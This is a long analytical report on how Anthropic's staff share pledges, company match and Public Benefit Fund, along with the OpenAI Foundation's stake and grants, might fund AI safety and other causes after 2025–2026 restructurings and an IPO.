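Unlike the founders' pledge, staff pledges carry a financial incentive. When an employee pledges some of her shares to charity, Anthropic adds shares of its own. The charity must be a 501(c)(3) organisation, which excludes election campaigns but includes the charities that run donor-advised funds. An employee can therefore have her gift matched before she has picked a cause.

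Anthropic matches share pledges three to one for employees who joined earlier, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for those who joined later, on up to a quarter. Canelakes traces both rates to plan documents that Anthropic filed with the S-1.

Suppose an early employee has 100,000 shares. She pledges 50,000 and Anthropic adds 150,000, so charities get 200,000 shares, worth $16.6 million at the IPO price. A newer colleague who also has 100,000 shares pledges 25,000 and Anthropic adds 25,000, so charities get 50,000 shares, worth $4.15 million.

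The older terms are exceptionally generous when tax is taken into account. If the early employee sold an $83 share that had cost her almost nothing, she would keep about $63 after federal tax. If she donated it, charities would receive $332. Few employees of any company have had such a strong incentive to give, and the employees with the best terms probably also own the most stock.

KSL reported that Anthropic pays its side of the match in Class N shares. These have the same economic value as the Class A shares that the public buys but carry no vote, so a charity that keeps them gains no say over Anthropic. The charity can raise money by selling the shares, which then become Class A shares.

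*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes another type of share, Class E, which gives staff votes on certain special matters. Anthropic allocates these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. Some people may therefore pledge partly to gain influence inside the company. That would explain a high pledge total, but we could infer little from the total about how quickly they will make grants.

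About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme, according to Canelakes, which would be around 2,650 of some 5,300 employees. The match reportedly cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, when the company was worth far less than it is now. At the IPO price, the same shares would be worth roughly $8 billion if the accountants valued them at the price in that year's buyback, and less if they used a later, higher price.

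### How much staff have pledged

Canelakes reports the best-known estimate, which the news site TechCrunch made on the day the shares began trading. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic's match would add roughly $53 billion, both at $95 a share.

The calculation that has circulated since the IPO works backwards from the match. It starts from about 550 million shares that Anthropic is said to have reserved for matching, 84% of them at the three-for-one rate:

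- 84% of 550 million is 462 million matching shares. At three for one, they correspond to 154 million shares pledged by staff.
- The other 88 million matching shares, at one for one, correspond to 88 million pledged shares.

Together that makes 242 million pledged shares, or $23 billion at $95 each.

TechCrunch's two totals imply a split very close to the one above. At $95 a share, $23 billion is 242 million pledged shares and $53 billion is 558 million matching shares. If the company matches every pledged share at either three to one or one to one, about 158 million shares were pledged at three to one and 84 million at one to one. This doesn't independently confirm the reserve of 550 million or the 84%, because the totals presumably come from the same inputs.

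The method also assumes that every reserved share matches an existing pledge. Staff have pledged less than $23 billion if Anthropic set aside some of the reserve for future pledges, and more if it has already handed over some matching shares, because the reserve excludes those. The method further assumes that the 84% refers to the company's matching shares. If it refers to the shares that staff pledged, the reserve implies only 205 million pledged shares, or $19.5 billion.

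Another figure suggests that the estimate isn't far too high. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, an Associated Press report from October, quotes Anthropic as saying that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that this includes the founders' pledge, the match and the 5% in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. The 5% came to 846.8 million shares, so the whole company had about 16.9 billion. On that basis, the founders' pledge is 8% of the company, the match 3.2% and the staff's own pledges 1.4%, which brings the total to 17.7% with the fund. Anthropic may have rounded up, or staff may have pledged more than estimated.

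The table shows how each amount changes with the share price. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, which makes up about half of TechCrunch's $156 billion total for Anthropic's charitable commitments. That total excludes the founders' pledge.

| Promised by | Shares | At $83 (IPO price) | At $97.17 (first close) | At $87.64 (23 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1.35 billion | $112bn | $131bn | $118bn |
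| Staff (estimate) | 242 million | $20bn | $24bn | $21bn |
| Company match (estimate) | 550 million | $46bn | $53bn | $48bn |

A small group probably made most of the staff pledges. Anthropic had a little over 800 employees when it bought back shares in 2025, according to The Decoder. If nearly everyone on the three-for-one terms had joined by then, at most several hundred people pledged the 154 million shares. Spread over 800 people, those pledges would average about $18 million each at $95 a share, or more if only half of them took part. With the match, each person would direct more than $70 million. What happens to the staff money therefore depends heavily on a few hundred early employees, whose views may differ from those of the thousands who joined later.

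### When the shares can reach charities

Staff had two chances to sell shares before the IPO, in a 2025 buyback that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and a February 2026 sale that valued it at $380 billion. Anyone who sold could have donated the proceeds, but there is no public total of such gifts.

Many employees preferred to wait before selling. At the time of the February sale, Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell, and that many employees seemed to think the company was worth more than $380 billion. They have been right so far. Anthropic's valuation at the IPO was 24 times its valuation in the 2025 buyback. The company issued new shares in between, so the price of each share rose less, to perhaps 15 times the buyback price.

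A donor who saw that happen may well be reluctant to give early. She can avoid choosing between growth and charity by moving the stock into a donor-advised fund and asking the fund to keep it. But she could then put off the grants for the same reason, for as long as she expects Anthropic to grow.

For now, the lock-up prevents the sale of most of the stock. For most holders it ends by 17 May 2027, and first-quarter results could end it sooner. Canelakes reports that the founders' lock-up runs until 18 November 2027, although third-quarter results could end it sooner and some of their shares become eligible for release around mid-May.

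Staff will therefore probably make their first large gifts of stock in spring or summer 2027, and most of the founders' gifts will probably come no earlier than that autumn. Grants would come later, because donors and their advisers need time to choose recipients. Safety organisations can't count on much of this money for their 2027 budgets.

### What has been paid so far

Anthropic has made several large commitments separate from the founders' pledge and the match. Most of them have little to do with AI safety.

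The company has promised $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and ways to address them. Another $150 million will pay for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the organisations use AI. In November the company pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for charities in the Bay Area through 2027. The first $500,000 went to GLIDE, a local charity, and to a food bank, a winter shelter and a toy programme run by firefighters.

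Anthropic's clearest spending on AI safety is political. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and supports candidates who favour regulation. Canelakes classes this as policy spending, separate from charity. By March, according to Transformer, employees had also personally donated $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates, including Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Donors make such gifts from taxed income and get no match, so they evidently cared a good deal about the outcome.

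The founders have given less away in public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children, according to KSL. No large grant to an AI safety charity from the founders' pledge or the staff match has become public, though gifts through donor-advised funds could easily have gone unnoticed.

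### Which causes are likely to benefit

Neither the founders' pledge nor the match reserves anything for AI safety. A founder could give the full 80% to hospitals, and an employee can get a match for a gift to almost any US charity.

The founders' public statements point, if anything, away from AI safety. In his essay, Dario Amodei justified the pledge by citing AI's economic effects. Daniela Amodei said in a May interview, reported by Boston 25 News, that she expected Anthropic's success to bring more support for disease research and for "ensuring that everyone around the world gets to share in the prosperity". These remarks are too general to show how either of them will divide the money. A founder who has spent a career worrying about AI risk may well fund safety work too, and may prefer not to say so while selling shares to the public.

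Most of the evidence about staff comes from their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Its members have traditionally favoured global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. At least 50 current and former employees have promised to give 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, according to the Turkish newspaper Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Dario Amodei became Giving What We Can's 43rd member in 2010. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined.

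Fifty people are less than 1% of Anthropic's current workforce, so most employees may have no connection with the movement. But Takvim describes the movement's influence as strongest among the first employees, who have the most stock and the best matching terms. If that is right, effective altruism will shape much more of the money than a headcount suggests. The article gives no source for this claim, or for its report that staff have invited charities to the company's offices and taken an interest in animal welfare.

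Charities' own expectations are similar but aren't much better as evidence. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a wild animal welfare research group, told the Associated Press that he expected "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, though he had been in contact with only a couple of Anthropic employees. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has invested in supplying more mobile phones so that it can reach more people if donations surge. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work from other donors. All three examples come from KSL, and they show that organisations are preparing for gifts, not that donors have chosen them.

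Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, wrote that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims, according to Transformer. Some of those groups would refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk.

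This evidence is too weak to support an estimate of the percentage that will go to AI safety, but even a small share would matter. Staff pledges and the match together were worth about $70 billion at the price on 23 November. If 5% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would add $350 million a year, compared with the roughly $570 million that all the funders in Manifund's breakdown gave in 2025. If 25% did, it would add about $1.7 billion a year, close to the total those funders expected to give in 2026.

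### Whether wealthy donors keep their promises

The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched in 2010. Its members promise to give away at least half of their wealth, and nearly 260 people and couples have joined. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed in 2024. Critics complain that there is little oversight to make members follow through (The Independent, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge*).

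The Giving Pledge's results look discouraging at first. The combined wealth of its original US members has grown by 283% in 15 years, according to a study by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, cited in Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025). Much of what they gave went to private foundations, so working charities received only part of it.

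The 283% is weaker evidence of broken promises than it sounds. That is a little over 9% a year, and US share prices rose more than fivefold over roughly the same period, so someone could have given away a substantial part of a fortune invested in shares and still ended up richer. Members also have until they die, or later, to give away half. The figure does show that fortunes can outgrow generous giving, so a donor who wants to give away most of a rapidly growing stake has to give a great deal each year.

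Wealthy founders have differed in how much they gave away. Andrew Carnegie gave away most of his steel fortune before he died, and the trust that received the rest still makes grants more than a century later. The railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt gave comparatively little apart from the $1 million that founded Vanderbilt University, according to The New Indian Express. Technology founders have usually started serious giving long after their company's IPO, and often after retiring. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg were exceptions, starting their philanthropy around the time of Facebook's IPO, according to Transformer.

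There are good reasons to think Anthropic's founders will do better than the average billionaire. Several of them cared about effective giving long before they were rich. Kaplan recalls that as doctoral students, he and Dario Amodei discussed which charities could do the most good. All seven founders have made the same promise, so anyone who breaks it will stand out. They can give without losing control of the company. Soskis, the historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that the combination of "extreme peril" and promise in AI should make its donors act more urgently than earlier ones. A founder who believes that AI will transform the world within a few years has little reason to leave the money for a foundation to spend over the next century.

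But the founders and staff may become less committed to their pledges over time. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that "value drift" had already happened among leading figures in the movement. Bankman-Fried, too, took the 10% pledge. The founders also have little time to choose charities while running one of the fastest-growing companies in the world. They promised to give away 80% of their wealth before they could sell more than a small part of their stock, and they may feel differently once they can spend the money.

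Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, has harshly criticised effective altruism, but he expects Anthropic's employees mostly to honour their pledges. The company's matching donations give him good reason to. An employee who keeps her shares loses the match, which on the older terms is three times her own gift. The more likely failure among staff is that they donate the shares on time but then leave them in donor-advised funds.

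Outsiders will be able to check some of the giving. Executives and directors of a listed US company must report gifts of its stock to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, within two business days. From 2027, those filings should show when the founders who hold such posts begin to give and how many shares they give. Most employees don't have to file anything, and the filings won't show when a donor-advised fund passes the money on.

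## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has promised shares as a company, in addition to those promised by its founders and staff and those it adds to staff gifts. On 18 October 2026, a month before the IPO, it announced it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. In the S-1 it filed eight days later, it reported having already contributed 846,840,960 non-voting Class N shares, 5% of its fully diluted total on 30 June.

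Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of a stockholder vote in the S-1. (The site discloses that it is built with Claude.) Stockholders may have approved the plan anyway, since private companies can usually get their approval in writing without a meeting.

### What the shares are worth

The fund's only known assets are Anthropic shares, so its value follows the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch's estimates, puts the stake at about $80 billion at $95 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that the shares later fell below the IPO price on 24 November, during a wider sell-off in technology stocks. They touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.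 UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports that they had recovered by 3 December, closing at $121.04.

| | Share price | Value of the fund's shares |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, 18 November | $83.00 | $70.3bn |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $82.3bn |
| Lowest price, 25 November | $73.85 | $62.5bn |
| Close on 3 December | $121.04 | $102.5bn |
| First milestone for adding shares | $124.50 | $105.4bn |

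The fund gained $40 billion on paper in eight days, about 70 times what all the funders in Manifund's breakdown gave to AI safety in 2025. It could lose that gain just as quickly. It also couldn't sell all its shares at these prices, because it holds about three-quarters as many as Anthropic sold in the IPO, including the extra shares the underwriters bought.

### How the fund could grow

Anthropic's board may add up to 2% more of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The October announcement did not specify the starting point, but the S-1 set it at the IPO price. The first three milestones are therefore $124.50, $186.75 and about $280.

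According to Token Runner, the new shares can be issued only if the stock has closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and its average over the ten days before they are issued is also above it. The highest price up to 3 December was $123.20, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, so even if the stock had closed above $124.50 every day from 4 December, it couldn't meet both conditions before mid-April 2027.

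Anthropic now has about 18 billion shares, counting those it has promised but not issued. The first addition could therefore be about 360 million shares, worth $45 billion at $124.50 each. After three additions, the fund's stake could reach a maximum of about 10% once dilution is counted, rather than the roughly 11% that Token Runner calculates. The IPO alone diluted the fund's stake from 5% to about 4.7%. At $280 a share, 10% of Anthropic would be worth nearly $550 billion.

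All of this is at the board's discretion. Anthropic compares the scheme to technology executives' pay awards, which grow as the company's value passes set targets, and says it is "directing that equity to the public benefit" instead. The two have similar structures, but an executive who meets the targets can demand the shares under a contract, while nobody can demand them on behalf of the fund.

### What the legal form allows

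The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), a kind of business whose owners set most of its rules, and Anthropic is its only owner. The company says it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) charity to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving". It might explore "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations", according to the blog post quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

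This reason is only partly convincing. Charities can already hand out money, as GiveDirectly does. But a US charity must serve a charitable purpose such as relieving poverty, so it might not be allowed to pay every translator who loses work to AI if many of them were comfortably off. An LLC could pay them all. Anthropic may also have a tax reason, though it hasn't given one. US companies can generally deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income, so giving a foundation $70 billion of stock at once would waste most of the deduction.

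This flexibility removes most of the protection that charity law gives the public. A private foundation with $102.5 billion would have to pay out about $5 billion a year, while the fund can pay nothing for as long as its owner likes. A foundation must also list its grants in a public tax return. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports, citing the Associated Press, that LLCs have to disclose less. Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make it harder to judge whether the fund benefits the public.

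Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund pays out and may donate, transfer or sell the shares. Ordinary investors have little say over who sits on the board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' Class F share gives them a majority of shareholders' votes. The trust should make it harder for investors to press the board to keep the money. But thezvi argues that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

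The arrangement is firmer than the founders' pledges, because Anthropic has issued the shares and reported the transfer to a regulator. It is still much weaker than a gift to a charity, because the owner of an LLC can normally take assets back out and Anthropic has published no terms that would prevent this. The main deterrent is the embarrassment of breaking a very public promise. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could probably also claim any cash the fund had kept from selling shares, just as FTX's creditors received the proceeds of FTX's Anthropic stake.

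In response to the complaint about governance, Anthropic said in October that it would describe the fund's structure and governance "in the coming months". It also plans to publish a report on progress towards its mission, according to Sultan and Shah of Reuters. Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to give shareholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, so the report may add little.

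No governance structure for the fund was public by early December. A delay of a few months is reasonable for a fund this large. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." But Anthropic could have made a binding commitment early, such as a minimum yearly payout, and settled the details later.

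### Who bears the cost

The fund has cost Anthropic almost no cash because the company created new shares and gave them to a subsidiary. The shares are legally outstanding, but Anthropic's accounts don't count them that way while the fund holds them. The accounts treat the company and its subsidiary as one business, and a business can't own part of itself.

That changes when the shares leave the fund. Today the other shares, about 17.2 billion, together have a claim on all of Anthropic. If the fund gave all its shares to charities, that claim would fall to about 95.3%. If the fund sold them instead, outsiders would also own the shares, but Anthropic would hold the proceeds until the fund spent them. Either way, the other shareholders bear the cost in proportion to what they own.

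Some of those shareholders have promised shares to charity. The founders' and staff pledges and the company's match are estimated to total about 2.1 billion shares, or an eighth of the 17.2 billion. So roughly an eighth of the fund's cost falls on other charitable gifts, and the total going to charity is a little smaller than the sum of the separate figures.

Gifts from the fund could also reduce Anthropic's reported profits. Companies normally record donated stock as an expense at its market value. If the fund donated a fifth of its shares at the 3 December price, the expense would be about $20 billion, more than the roughly $17 billion in revenue that MarketBeat gives for Anthropic's latest quarter. No cash would leave the company, but a board that worries about reported profits might prefer small gifts.

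The timing has attracted suspicion. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, linked the announcement to the coming IPO and to the public's increasingly negative reaction to AI. Anthropic certainly had reason to want good publicity that month, but it also had another good reason to act before the IPO. People who bought shares in November could read about the fund in the prospectus and offer less if they objected, so most of the cost of the first 5% fell on earlier holders, including the founders and staff. If Anthropic had created the fund in December, the new investors would have paid for a gift they hadn't known about when they bought their shares.

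These investors will share the cost of any later additions, though the milestones mean they will have made money first. Someone who bought at $83 would have gained $41.50 a share at the first milestone, and an addition of 2% would reduce that gain by about $2.40.

### Whether the fund pays for AI safety

Anthropic has named only one problem that the fund might address, AI's effects on workers. It had already committed $200 million to studying and responding to these effects, but said that "bolder approaches may be needed." The fund might give to nonprofits or make direct payments, which could serve almost any cause. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* describes both as possibilities, without budgets or named beneficiaries.

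The fund may not have made its first commitment yet. UA.News, following TechCrunch, describes the $200 million as coming from the fund, while EconoTimes treats it as separate. If it comes from the fund, it is about 0.2% of what the shares were worth on 3 December. A company representative told TechCrunch that the $50 million for San Francisco charities did not come from the fund. No payment from the fund has become public.

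Elon Musk, who runs Anthropic's competitor xAI, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic's announcement already allowed for direct payments, but to "specific populations" and on terms the board would choose. The main attraction of Musk's simpler proposal is that it would remove the board's discretion. But displaced workers would get the same amount as people whose jobs were safe, and the payments would be small. At the 3 December price, the shares would come to about $300 for each person in the United States, or $12.50 for each person in the world.

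Help for workers who lose their jobs to AI would be valuable, but it isn't AI safety work in the usual sense. Mass unemployment is arguably a serious harm from advanced AI, but paying people after they lose their jobs compensates them for that harm without making it less likely. Research into policies that prevent sudden job losses would have a better claim to count as safety work, and some of the $200 million may pay for that.

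Business Today reports that Anthropic does research on safety and on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, as part of its ordinary business because this work has commercial value as well as public benefits. Anthropic has given this as its reason for keeping its own safety research out of the fund, which is meant to support other things. One clear advantage is that Anthropic can't easily relabel its existing research budget as charity.

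The same reasoning could support grants to outside safety groups. An independent laboratory that looks for dangerous flaws in Claude, or a researcher who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, may do the public a lot of good without helping Anthropic's sales. A company that paid only for research with commercial value would underfund such work. The fund could therefore become a large source of safety money without changing its stated reasoning, but Anthropic hasn't said it wants this.

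The fund could not support some safety work. Anthropic says it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. That keeps the company from using a public benefit fund to buy political influence, but it also rules out campaigns for AI regulation, which many people in the field consider urgent. Token Runner notes that the ban appears in the announcement but not in the S-1. METR takes no money from AI companies, which would include a grant from a fund that Anthropic owns.

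As with the staff pledges, even a small share of the fund's giving would matter for AI safety. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as a foundation must, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, safety groups would receive about $500 million a year. That is nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's breakdown gave in 2025.

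## The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic owns the fund that is supposed to give its shares away. In October 2025 the foundation received about 26% of OpenAI's shares. It is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. It has paid out only a tiny part of this wealth. It can also stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, which ordinary grantmakers can't do.

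### How a research charity became a shareholder

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2016 it asked the US Internal Revenue Service to recognise it as a charity. The application described a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. OpenAI wrote that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, and that it would make its research freely available.

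OpenAI had received roughly $130 million in donations, far too little to pay for the computing power that large models need, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Once all the investors and employees had reached their caps, any further returns would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary.

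Most of the nonprofit's work moved to the subsidiary. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

Investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the company in exchange for shares. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped the proposal and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

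OpenAI needed the support of the Delaware and California attorneys general because a US charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California.

The recapitalisation of 28 October 2025 replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of shares the warrant covers.

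### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal on several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
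- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the foundation's board. It can require the company to take safety measures, up to halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least one other director who was not also a company director.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

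The foundation's control therefore rests on its right to appoint directors and would not change if its 26% stake grew or shrank. These conditions are much firmer than anything Anthropic has published about its own fund, because public officials can enforce them. But they mostly concern who controls OpenAI and place few requirements on how the foundation uses its money.

### Whether 26% was a fair price

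The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps. Critics, including a coalition of California charities, argued that this claim was worth far more than what the nonprofit received in return. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the deal potentially the largest theft in human history.

Whether they are right depends mostly on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The total that the caps allowed everyone else to receive isn't public, but suppose it was $1 trillion. If OpenAI returned $800 billion to its owners over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, but would receive $208 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure, but would receive $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the warrant adds. The two structures pay the nonprofit the same amount if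 OpenAI returns about $1.35 trillion.

The nonprofit's claim under the old structure was also weaker than it looked. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a total cap of $1 trillion would reach about $6.2 trillion after ten years, and the nonprofit would do better under the old structure than the new one only if OpenAI returned more than $8.4 trillion.

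The price of employees' shares suggests that the deal moved some value away from the nonprofit. Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI's stock units sold for about $430 each shortly before the recapitalisation and were worth roughly $483 soon after it, partly because the nonprofit now had a smaller claim on future profits. If the other shareholders' 74% was worth $370 billion after the deal, that rise added about $40 billion to its value. The nonprofit may have lost less than this, since the rise had other causes too, or more, since buyers who paid $430 may already have expected the restructuring.

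In February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including control of OpenAI, and the board refused. The refusal looks wise because eight months later the nonprofit held shares worth a third more than the bid and still had control. The settlement looks less generous as a percentage of the company, since the bid equalled 62% of OpenAI's last completed valuation, $157 billion, and about 37% of the $260 billion at which SoftBank was then negotiating to invest.

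A 26% stake seems like reasonable compensation if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but poor compensation if it becomes by far the most profitable company in history. OpenAI designed the profit caps for the second case, so that if advanced AI took over much of the economy's work, most of the profit would go to a charity working for everyone. The warrant restores some of this, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing its size.

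Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, has also challenged the change in court. He accuses Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit, and in January 2026 he asked for up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. WTOP News reported in March 2026 that the case was heading for trial in California. A verdict wouldn't settle whether the foundation's 26% stake was fair, since the case is mainly about what OpenAI's leaders promised Musk as a donor.

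### What the stake is worth

OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at $130 billion in October 2025. This figure is 26% of the company's $500 billion valuation at the time and excludes the warrant.

The $167 billion figure comes from the tax filing that The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026. Charities file these returns many months after the year they cover, so this one shows the foundation's finances on 31 December 2025. The total consists of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to Slashdot. The equity implies that OpenAI was worth about $540 billion, a little more than in October 2025. The rights are presumably the warrant. If so, the $26.8 billion is an estimate of the present value of a chance at more shares in 2040, and the foundation can't spend it.

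Neither figure reflects the rise in OpenAI's valuation during 2026. A funding round in March valued the company at $852 billion, which would make a 26% stake worth $222 billion if the round had not diluted it. OpenAI raised about $122 billion in that round by issuing new shares, which reduced everyone else's percentage by about a seventh and would have cut the foundation's from 26% to roughly 22%.

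| Date | What the figure covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% of a $500bn company | $130bn |
| 31 December 2025 | Equity in the tax filing | $140bn |
| 31 December 2025 | Equity plus rights to further shares | $167bn |
| March 2026 | 26% of an $852bn company, ignoring new shares | $222bn |
| March 2026 | About 22% of an $852bn company | $190bn |

The best estimate for the spring of 2026 is therefore about $190 billion, plus the warrant. All these values depend on what a few investors paid for a small part of a private company, and the foundation couldn't have sold its whole stake at those prices.

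### What the foundation has promised and paid

On the day of the recapitalisation, the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. It did not say how quickly it would spend the money (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits*, December 2025).

On 24 March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, in an update from its chair, Bret Taylor, published by OpenAI. This includes early spending towards the $25 billion. One billion dollars is less than 0.8% of what the stake was worth in October 2025, and at that pace the $25 billion would take up to 25 years to spend.

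Even so, it would be a huge increase over the $7.6 million the nonprofit granted in 2024. At least $1.95 million of that went to AI safety, according to Observer: $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, then run by the Meridian Institute, and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists created in 2023 with over $10 million, pays for independent research and testing, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

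In 2025 the foundation awarded about $41 million, nearly all of it to community groups. These grants came from its People-First AI Fund, which it set up after an advisory commission urged it to do more for communities. The 208 recipients included journalism organisations, and few specialised in technology, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The foundation gave more than five times as much in total as in 2024, but AI safety seems to have received less.

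The foundation has announced much larger grants since then, mostly for other causes:

| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease research | $100m | Announced April 2026 |
| Scientific datasets for health research | over $125m | Announced September 2026 |
| AI resilience | over $130m | Being finalised in June 2026 |
| People-First AI Fund, first year | $50m | $40.5m awarded in 2025, $9.5m in 2026 |
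| People-First AI Fund, second year | $50m | 163 recipients named in October 2026 |

The health data grants include one for cancer vaccine research and another to preserve records from failed drug trials (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). The second year of community grants favours support services, the arts and local journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The foundation also has a jobs programme and smaller projects such as forecasting for farmers. In October the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services.

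The foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September, according to Inside Philanthropy, or about 0.12% of the $167 billion in its tax filing. The $130 million for AI resilience was 16% of the $815 million the foundation had announced by then, though the resilience figure dates from June and has probably grown. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 would be a quarter of the promised $1 billion. The foundation hasn't said how much of the money it has paid out went to safety.

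### What counts as AI resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, left the company in 2026 to run the resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he compares AI with fire and electricity, which caused terrible accidents until people developed fire departments, insulated wires, building codes and independent testing. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought safety depended primarily on technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He still considers alignment critical but now thinks it is only part of the problem.

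The programme starts with four areas:

- **Biosecurity:** preventing engineered pandemics, detecting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment and treatments.
- **Cybersecurity:** helping organisations that can't afford strong defences against AI-assisted attacks.
- **Model safety:** research on alignment, and independent institutions that test AI models.
- **Young people:** research on how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development.

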